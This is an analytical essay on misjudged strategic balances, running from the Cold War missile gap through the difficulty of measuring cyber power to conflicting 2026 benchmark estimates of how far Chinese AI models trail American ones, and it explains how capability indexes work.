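| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | no figure |
| August 1958 | up to 500 missiles | no figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 50, 150 or 200, by agency | 200, 400 or 700, by agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | 75–125 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

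### What the satellites found

The United States had photographed Soviet territory with the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, but the flights missed most of the places where missiles might be. They ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2. That August, the first film came back from a satellite in the secret CORONA programme. This mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though with much less detail.

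The estimates still took a year to fall. Ruling out hundreds of missile sites required photographs of every place where they might be. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had hardly any ICBMs. The agencies did not rely on his word alone, and in June they still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers.

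Photographs taken that summer showed what a real launch complex looked like, and many suspected sites turned out to have nothing of the kind. In September, the agencies therefore lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas, so their estimate was still an inference. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

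The first Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities, and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Analysts concluded that, because of these drawbacks, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a better model. The missile's successful tests had not shown that the Soviet military wanted many of them.

### The election and the build-up

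By then, the supposed gap had affected American politics. Senator John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which he won by about 113,000 votes out of 68 million. Almost any issue might have decided so close an election, and no one can show that this one did. Air & Space Forces Magazine states that Kennedy knew all along from government briefings that the gap favoured the United States. This is unlikely, because the official estimate in August 1960 still forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles.

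President Eisenhower had better grounds for doubt. He had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him wary of the missile gap. His best evidence might have calmed the public debate, but it was too valuable to publish because it would have revealed the U-2 flights, which he kept secret even from the senators who attacked him.

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Kennedy then sped up two of the most important, the Polaris submarine missile and the Minuteman ICBM. The Air Force first asked for several thousand Minutemen and later for 2,000, and the administration settled on 1,000. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the Air Force feared the Navy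 was getting ahead of it. Rivalry between the services would therefore have pushed the number up even without a missile gap. Still, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, conceded in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

### Telling Khrushchev

The September estimate arrived during a crisis over Berlin, as Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to give up their rights there. American officials had to decide whether to tell him that they knew how few ICBMs he had. According to Weapons and Warfare, telling him might weaken his threats, but it might also alarm him into a rapid build-up and show him how good American intelligence had become.

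The administration went public on 21 October 1961, when Gilpatric told business leaders in Virginia that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* include his figure of 600 heavy bombers able to reach the Soviet Union. Kennedy had read the speech beforehand. Gilpatric later said it was meant to warn the Soviet Union over Berlin and to persuade European allies to spend more on conventional forces.

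Khrushchev could have dismissed a speech as a boast. According to a letter in the National Library of Medicine, apparently from someone involved, American officials also gave detailed briefings to NATO governments, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them. This was a clever answer to Fearon's problem, because a government is more likely to believe what its own spies have stolen than what its rival has announced.

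The speech's effect on Berlin is hard to judge. It cannot have caused Khrushchev to drop his deadline for a settlement, because he had done so four days earlier. The corrected estimate also created a new danger. In September, a White House study had proposed that the United States be ready to start a general war with a strike aimed mainly at the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. A few unprotected launchers at known locations made a tempting target, and Soviet leaders now had reason to fear that the Americans could find them.

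### The link to Cuba

In 1962, Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. According to Weapons and Warfare, he planned to install 24 launchers for medium-range missiles and 16 for longer-range ones. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the 40 in Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based launchers able to hit the United States.

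Historians long assumed that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba because the Americans had exposed his weakness. Some direct evidence supports this view. John Lewis Gaddis reports in *The Cold War* (2008) that in April 1962 Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would need a decade to match American long-range missiles, and asked why it should not "throw a hedgehog at Uncle Sam's pants". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba.

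Gaddis nevertheless rejects exposure as the main reason and gives more weight to Khrushchev's attachment to the Cuban revolution. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. On 30 October 1962, two days after agreeing to withdraw the missiles, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that his main aim had been to save the revolution. His statement deserves some skepticism, because Kennedy had just promised not to invade Cuba and this account let Khrushchev claim success. American missiles in Turkey and the dispute over Berlin may also have motivated him.

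There is fairly good evidence that Soviet inferiority influenced Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, but the evidence that Gilpatric's speech did so is weak and rests mostly on timing. The speech took away Khrushchev's ability to bluff, but he had always known how few ICBMs he had and would have had reason to want missiles in Cuba even if the Americans had kept quiet. The earlier American overestimate of Soviet missiles may have mattered at least as much as its correction, because it encouraged a build-up that was widening the actual American lead.

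### Why deterrence survived the error

The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war in these years. This is only modest evidence that deterrence worked, since no one knows whether either would have attacked without it. But the February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. If deterrence had needed an accurate shared estimate, an error that large should have severely strained it.

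The direction of the error made it less dangerous. In Fearon's example, bargaining fails when both sides are too optimistic. In the missile gap, the United States was ahead but feared it was falling behind, while the Soviet Union knew the truth. Their estimated chances of winning probably added up to less than 100%, which makes a settlement easier. The missile gap therefore does little to challenge Blainey's argument. A harder test would have been an American government that believed the Soviet Union had four missiles when it had 200.

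The size of the error also mattered less than it seemed. In February 1960, the agencies calculated that a Soviet force of 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage SAC's bases, but that the Soviet Union would still have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, surviving missiles, aircraft carriers and submarines (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*). On that calculation, a surprise attack would bring nuclear weapons down on Soviet territory whether the Soviet Union had four launchers or 500.

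Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, were less confident. They thought even a fraction of the forecast force might disarm SAC. Kaplan points out that they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles and considered these numbers cautious, unaware that some agencies were predicting only 50. Their warnings helped persuade the Air Force to disperse its bombers and keep some in the air. The false estimate therefore encouraged both a much larger American arsenal and measures that made retaliation more certain.

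The Soviet Union also deterred the United States, with far fewer missiles. The September 1961 estimate found that the tiny Soviet ICBM force was a limited threat to American nuclear forces but a grave one to some American cities. The Soviet Union also had bombers, missile submarines and about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. An American first strike would have had to destroy nearly all of these to avoid a catastrophe.

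The balance could hold despite a large error because one surviving weapon could destroy a city, and because both countries had several kinds of nuclear force, so a wrong estimate of ICBMs did not make every other estimate wrong. A Soviet launch complex also took more than 18 months to build, which gave analysts a chance to photograph it and correct their figures before the real force grew large. Another technology may or may not share these features.

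Errors in estimating Soviet forces mattered more for the arms race than for deterrence. American intelligence agencies first overestimated the Soviet missile force, when it barely existed, and then underestimated its buildup. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* recounts that American forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

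## Cyber power: a balance nobody has managed to measure

Governments have broken into each other's computers since at least the 1980s, and many now have military units that do this. The United States, Russia and China are all heavily involved, but no two of them have agreed on a limit to cyber forces or a way to count them. Cyber rivals have nothing like the satellite photographs that disproved the missile gap, so a mistaken estimate can last much longer.

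### Knowledge, access and people

Most cyber operations begin with a flaw in software. Attackers write code that exploits the flaw to enter a network, then install a payload, which steals or destroys data. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

A state's cyber capability consists of knowledge of flaws, access to networks and people who can use both. Code is easy to copy, so the number of copies a state holds is a poor measure of its capability. Access takes time to gain, and CIRSD notes that attackers cannot launch a sophisticated strike on a well-defended target within days unless they have already infiltrated it. A state's current strength therefore depends on break-ins it made months ago that its rival has not found.

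People are easier to count in principle, but governments usually classify the numbers, and a headcount could mislead anyway. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, explains why in the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. Many states have set up military cyber commands since about 2010, but few have conducted disruptive operations. Some commands, including the German and Dutch ones, need a parliamentary mandate to act. A unit that cannot operate in peacetime, even to spy, struggles to recruit, train and keep good people.

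### Revealing a tool can destroy it

Some military capabilities, unlike a tank, can stop working once the enemy learns about them, because they depend on a weakness the enemy could fix. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?*. Their *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) gives the example of alleged American techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch. North Korea might not believe a mere announcement that the United States could do this, but proof could let it find and remove the weakness. Japan had the same problem with its war plan in 1904.

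Green and Long nevertheless think that states should sometimes reveal such capabilities. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that the choice depends on whether the state has another way to do the same job and how quickly the adversary could fix the weakness being exploited. An irreplaceable capability should stay secret if the adversary could easily fix that weakness. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme to interfere with Soviet military command, CANOPY WING, and gave Moscow no hint of it. A state can safely reveal a capability when it has a substitute and the adversary's fix would be slow. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United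 States had other sources, and changing Soviet procedures and encryption would have been expensive.

Whether a state should hide or reveal a capability can change with time. In the 1960s, the United States hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines because it expected the Soviet Union to find a remedy. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, gave the secret away. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered much of its ability to track them, and its admirals talked about this openly in Congress. They were confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines, and they wanted Moscow to see how costly it would be to compete.

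Long also distinguishes war, crisis and peacetime. In a major war, a state will use the capabilities it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Long sees the most value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when doing so can steer a rival's spending for years.

This reasoning favours secrecy for most cyber tools, because patching software usually takes far less time than building a new submarine. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends that states try to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Soviet intelligence learn that the technology worked while feeding it false details. This is harder with cyber tools, because a state that threatens a particular power grid shows the grid's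 owner where to look. Holmes adds that a weapon too secret for realistic practice may perform badly when used. A government can therefore misjudge its own strength as well as its rival's.

### Tools that expire

Cyber tools can lose their value even if nobody reveals them. A software maker may happen to fix the flaw a tool relies on, or the target may replace its computers. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that a tool's life depends on the type of flaw, access and payload, and on the attacker and defender. He concludes that short-lived tools favour great powers. The likely reason is that they have the resources to keep replacing what they lose.

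Some cyberweapons still work after their first use. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the target must detect the attack, find the flaw, analyse the code, and then write and install a patch. Many organisations are slow to install patches. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been exploiting. Two months later, criminals or spies using the NSA's leaked tool still infected more than 200,000 computers with a program called WannaCry.

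A warhead count can stay roughly right for years, but a count of cyber tools could be out of date within months. If half of a state's tools expire each year, a state with 100 must develop 50 more annually to keep its position. An analyst with an accurate count in January would learn little about December's total without estimating how fast the state finds new flaws, which is even harder to observe.

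### Effects that depend on the target

Stuxnet, the best-known cyber weapon, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. Journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel. Smeets describes two versions, one that interfered with valves and another that changed the centrifuges' speed. The damage looked random, and Iran reportedly fired some of its scientists for incompetence. To test the code, the attackers built a replica of part of the plant with centrifuges from Libya. This required nuclear engineers as well as hackers. Most of this work would have been useless against a dam or an air-defence system, so Stuxnet was more a plan for attacking one plant than a general-purpose weapon.

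The victim's reaction also affects the damage. In 2021, criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but never reached the machinery that controlled the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself because it could not bill customers and feared that the malicious software would spread. The shutdown interrupted the fuel supply to much of the American east coast.

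### The same access serves spying and attack

An intruder who can read a network's files can often delete them too. In 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had entered the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They concluded that it was preparing for sabotage in a future conflict, partly because these networks held little worth spying on. China denied responsibility.

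The defender often cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether the intruder wants to spy or to attack. States have always tolerated espionage, and a treaty against access would ban something none of them intends to give up. If a treaty banned only attacks, it would permit every step before the attack itself, which may take minutes.

### Two attempts at a ranking

The Belfer Center at Harvard tried to measure cyber power with public data. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) scored 30 countries on seven objectives: domestic surveillance, defence, control of information, foreign intelligence, commercial gain, destroying an adversary's infrastructure, and shaping international rules. It used 27 indicators of capability and 32 of intent. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) used 29 capability indicators and added an eighth objective,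 making money.

The capability indicators include military cyber staff, computer infection rates and the share of the population online. Voo and colleagues rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets the minimum score and the highest gets the maximum, which means a country's score can fall without the country getting weaker. They then average the capability scores for each objective, multiply each average by an intent score, and add up the results. The intent score is based on published strategies, official statements and attacks that others have attributed to the country.

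Multiplying capability by intent makes a large difference to the rankings. Suppose a secretive state has a capability score of 60 for some objective but an intent score of only 0.3 because it publishes nothing. Its result is 18. A state with half the capability but an intent score of 0.7 gets 21 and ranks higher.

*Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), a mainly qualitative study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research organisation in London, assessed 15 states in seven categories. Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) lists these as strategy, command, intelligence, digital empowerment and dependence, security and resilience, global leadership, and offensive capability. The study placed only the United States in the first tier, which is for states with world-leading strengths in every category. The second tier is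 for states with such strengths in some categories, and the third is for states with some strengths or potential strengths but significant weaknesses.

| Country | Belfer rank, 2020 | Belfer rank, 2022 | IISS tier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | First |
| China | 2 | 2 | Second |
| Russia | 4 | 3 | Second |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | Second |
| Israel | 11 | 19 | Second |
| Japan | 9 | 16 | Third |
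| Vietnam | 20 | 8 | Third |

The 2022 index and the IISS assessment differ most clearly on Vietnam. The index ranked Vietnam eighth, eleven places above Israel, although IISS had put Israel a tier above Vietnam. Vietnam's capability had hardly changed since 2020, but its intent rank had risen from 16th to third. It was also one of only four countries with any score for making money through cyber operations. Russia scored zero on that measure, despite the many ransomware gangs based on its territory, because its government does not declare that aim and the index excludes criminal groups. The figures for military cyber staff in Vietnam and eight other countries were estimates.

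The 2022 index ranks Israel 23rd of 30 in offensive capability, well below Brazil, while IISS considers Israel's capability significant. Voo and colleagues suspect that secrecy lowers Israel's rank. They also concede that they cannot measure the sophistication of attacks from public data, and that the most successful operations may never become public.

The Belfer index measures how widely a state visibly uses cyber means, and IISS judges how good a state is at using them. The IISS tiers are probably the better guide to who would do more damage in a war, but they depend on expert judgement that a rival government has no reason to accept. The Belfer index has a published formula, but its results can be unstable. China fell from first in defence in 2020 to 21st in 2022, much more likely because the data and indicators changed than because Chinese security collapsed.

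Both rankings place the United States ahead of China. The IISS study's lead author told the South China Morning Post, in *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*, that the main reason was the more advanced American digital economy. According to a Financial Times headline, China was at least a decade behind. Beecroft (2021), in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, thought this assessment too comforting. China prefers operations that avoid open confrontation, and much of the data it steals may become useful only years later, so a ranking at one moment misses some of what China has gained.

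### What restrained states instead

States have limited their cyber operations without agreeing on a balance. Smeets traces many of these limits to older habits among intelligence services, which learned from practice what their rivals would tolerate. Fear of escalation also played a part. President Obama worried about the legal implications of Stuxnet but preferred it to bombing Iran. In 2016, his administration considered cyber retaliation against Russia for interfering in the American election, but held back before the vote, partly because Russia might have attacked voting systems in response.

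The most specific agreement came in September 2015, when Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with such theft in 2014 and was threatening sanctions. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, such as China's theft of American government personnel records, which was discovered in 2015 and affected more than 20 million people. Because the ban depended on the purpose of the theft, the United States would have to show who received the stolen data and why to prove a violation.

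The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in 2014, before the understanding, and Xi was also reorganising the military and fighting corruption in it. Some groups may also have become harder to detect. In November 2018, the NSA official Rob Joyce said that China was well outside the agreement's bounds, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a campaign against technology companies that had continued into 2018. The understanding probably reduced commercial theft for a while, mainly because China wanted to avoid sanctions.

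At the United Nations, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms. One was that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, Russian military hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A Chinese general, Hao Yeli, described the making of cyber rules that same month as great powers "playing a chess game of interests", as quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*

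In 2018, the United States adopted a more active policy called persistent engagement because officials had concluded that threats of retaliation were not stopping routine intrusions. US Cyber Command would instead confront hackers continuously, including in foreign networks, and the White House made it easier to approve operations. During the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political propaganda. Its teams also search allied countries' networks, by invitation, and publish some of the hostile code they find. Publication lets everyone defend against the code, so its owners have less time to use it.

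### Stability or continuous conflict

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two theorists of persistent engagement, describe the result as an agreed competition. Rivals constantly steal, disrupt and spy, but they mostly avoid effects that would resemble an armed attack, and they learn where the limits are through repeated contact. No known cyber operation has started a war between major powers, which gives this view some support. Some operations may have replaced violence. In June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

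Critics say the conflict never stops and could get worse. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, has warned that each side may mistake the other's forward defence for aggression and respond by stepping up its own operations. Restraint has also failed badly at times. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread worldwide and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

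Cyber attacks are routine and both sides keep looking for new tools, so the competition is not a stable balance. The limit on escalation has been stable, though, and seems to depend largely on forces outside cyberspace. The United States, Russia and China can all answer a devastating cyber attack with missiles, and a typical intrusion gains far too little to justify that risk. Peace can therefore survive even wildly wrong estimates of cyber strength. Volt Typhoon is worrying because sabotage at the start of a war over Taiwan would gain the attacker much more than stealing files.

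### AI and the stock of secret flaws

In 2026, AI made software flaws much easier to find. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

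AI that makes software flaws easier to find threatens the secret stockpiles of them that governments built up when finding them was harder. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. At that rate, about 75 of 100 flaws would still be secret after five years. If AI raised the rate to 40%, about eight would be. No public data show the current rate, but it has very likely risen.

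Attackers can still use a flaw after it is discovered, until someone fixes it. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had reviewed a public list of flaws Anthropic found with AI, and counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Attackers can also use AI to replace the flaws they lose. The size of an old stockpile therefore matters less than how quickly a state can find new flaws and repair its own systems, and both increasingly depend on the quality of its AI models. A government that expects its tools to stop working soon also has more reason to use them. States whose missiles are exposed to attack face a similar pressure, but it is weaker for cyber tools because a cyber attack rarely prevents the victim from retaliating.

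### Which obstacles carry over to AI

AI shares some of these obstacles. Methods and skilled people matter in both fields, and neither can be measured from photographs. The value of an AI model also depends on the setting, since an army with poor data and untrained staff will get less from it than a well-prepared army will. Peaceful and hostile uses overlap even more for AI than for network access. The same model can be used to repair a bank's software and to look for ways into a rival's power grid.

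The other obstacles to measuring cyber power are weaker for AI. Large AI projects need data centres that satellites can see, whereas a cyber unit can work from an ordinary office. A developer can show that its model solves hard mathematics problems without letting a rival switch that ability off, although governments may still hide their best models. A model usually keeps working after others learn about it, but loses its relative value when rivals build better ones. This may happen quickly, but it is easier to follow than a cyber tool becoming useless in secret.

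Cyber rivals have tolerated very poor estimates of each other's capabilities because a single intrusion rarely changes the balance of power. Governments may be less tolerant of such errors about AI, since they may believe that a lead in AI could change that balance.

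## Benchmark scores: how far China trailed the United States in 2026

During 2026, published estimates put Chinese AI models anywhere from 2.7% to nine months behind American ones. Most of these estimates come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models. Benchmark scores are often public, unlike cyber tools, so they seem natural for two governments to count. The estimates conflict partly because they use different tests and partly because some measure the gap in points and others in time.

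### Where the estimates came from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March. It used scores from the Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. The Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese score.

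This percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the two models would have 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4% with the same votes. The 39-point gap is more informative because, under the usual chess rating formula, it implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

The 6% and 3% figures come from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of Bloomberg, and measure the gap in scores on the LiveBench benchmark. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, the gap was 9% in May and 6% in June. It fell to 3% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. LiveBench scores have a natural zero, so they can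 be compared as percentages, but the size of the gap depends on whether one compares points earned or points missed. DeepSeek earned about 3% fewer points than Anthropic's model but missed 14% more, 18.9 out of 100 compared with 16.6.

Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months, or roughly one generation of models, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). He is well placed to judge, but the article gives no method for his estimate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, a figure from a Tom's Hardware headline in late November, and named export controls and a crackdown on copying American models among the causes. Ahmed was warning about how bad the lag might get, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

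The American government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI based the estimate on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old.

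The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* challenged CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V4, which showed a widening gap. An independent index showed a roughly constant one, and The Decoder suspected that CAISI had a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, but Epoch AI, a research organisation with no government role, reached a similar number. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

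The most detailed comparison is of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that it trailed the US frontier by about one and a half months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and by about five months on Epoch AI's. Each index combines many tests.

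| Period in 2026 | Estimated gap | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2.7% | Stanford HAI | Votes on the Arena |
| May | 8 months | CAISI | Nine benchmarks |
| June | 6% | The Next Web | LiveBench |
| July | 1.5 or 5 months | scaling01 | Two combined indexes |
| September | 3% | 观察者网 | LiveBench |
| October | 2–3 months | China Daily | Zhang's judgement |
| November | Up to 9 months | Ahmed | Headline warning |

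Sources disagree about which country has led. Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, but on Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Opinion in Washington shifted quickly after Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

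### Why percent and months can move in opposite directions

Suppose the leading country tests its best model every six months on the same benchmark, and the scores are 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The later scores bunch together because no model can get more than 100%. A rival that stays six months behind gets each score one test later. When the leader reaches 50%, the rival's score is 46% lower. When the leader reaches 88%, it is 17% lower, and when the leader reaches 98%, it is only 3% lower. The percentage gap nearly closes even though the rival is still six months behind.

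Now suppose the rival has slipped to nine months behind by the last test, on which it scores about 92% to the leader's 98%. When the leader scored 88%, the rival was six months behind and scored 17% lower. The lag has grown, yet the rival's score is now only 6% lower. Many real benchmarks approach their ceilings. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. A shrinking percentage gap is therefore weak evidence that China is catching up, unless the top scores are still well below the test's maximum.

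On a scale with no ceiling, the gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For other models, Epoch AI puts the rise at 6 points a year. A rival seven months behind would trail by 3.5 points at the slower pace and by about 8 at the faster one.

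Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. Some developers, including most leading Chinese companies, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that these open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At a steady 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. An 8-point gap can still be a four-month lag if the best closed models recently jumped ahead.

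The seven-month average measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Scaling01 also estimated how long it would take a Chinese model to match the best American one. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the trend implied that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months later. This forward gap is harder to estimate because it depends on a forecast, but it matters more for the commitment problem. A government deciding whether to act now wants to know how long its present advantage or disadvantage will last, and the seven-month average indicates this only if both countries keep advancing at the same speed.

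### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's index is an example of a capability index, which gives each model one number fitted statistically from its scores on many tests. A plain average would be unfair, because a model that took only hard tests would look worse than one that took only easy tests. The index deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. The formula for a model's expected score on a test is

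score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both in the same units. α is the test's sharpness, or how steeply scores rise as capability increases. σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%.

On a test with α = 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the test's difficulty, since σ(2) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, since σ(−1) is 0.27. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart. If the test were twice as sharp, with α = 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart, because a sharp test turns a small difference in capability into a large difference in scores.

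The next step is to link tests of different difficulty. Suppose the stronger model also takes a harder test with α = 1 and scores 27%. The model is 1 unit below the harder test and 2 units above the first, so the harder test is 3 units above the first. If a third model then scores 50% on the harder test, it is 1 unit above the stronger model and 4 units above the weaker one, even though it never took the first test.

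No one knows α or D beforehand, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the whole table of known scores. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI has to choose a scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. CAISI fixes its scale differently. On the scale it used for Kimi K3, gaining 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance would go to odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

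Most models have scores on only some of the tests, which makes their index scores very uncertain. In one version of the index, Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145.3, with a range of 139.5 to 152.5. That range is 13 points wide, or about 11 months of progress at the recent pace, and it includes GPT-5's score. Scaling01's early estimate for Kimi K3 was 155.5, with a narrower range of 153.9 to 158.2. That range still covers almost four months of progress, compared with an estimated lag of about five months.

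### Whether the index can measure the size of a gap

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, that scales like this can rank AI models but cannot show how far apart they are. Lewis begins by contrasting an exam with a thermometer. Each extra degree Celsius on an ordinary thermometer is the same amount of extra heat. But if three pupils get 3, 4 and 6 out of 10 in mathematics, their marks don't show that the gap in ability between the second and third is exactly twice the gap between the first and second.

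Lewis argues that a capability index, which replaces raw scores with units, does not solve this problem because the units come from the choice of curve. On an S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% is a gain of one unit, and so is going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the second gain is only about two-thirds of the first. The data do not settle which curve is right. According to a footnote in the post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the index's designers tried both shapes, and each explained about 86% or 87% of the variation in scores.

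The index also assumes that all tests follow the same curve, differing only in difficulty and sharpness. Lewis doubts this for tests as varied as chess puzzles and programming jobs. If each test can have its own curve, the data still show which model is better, but the distances between models could be almost anything.

A further problem is that researchers design new tests to separate the models available at the time. Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier ones. Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

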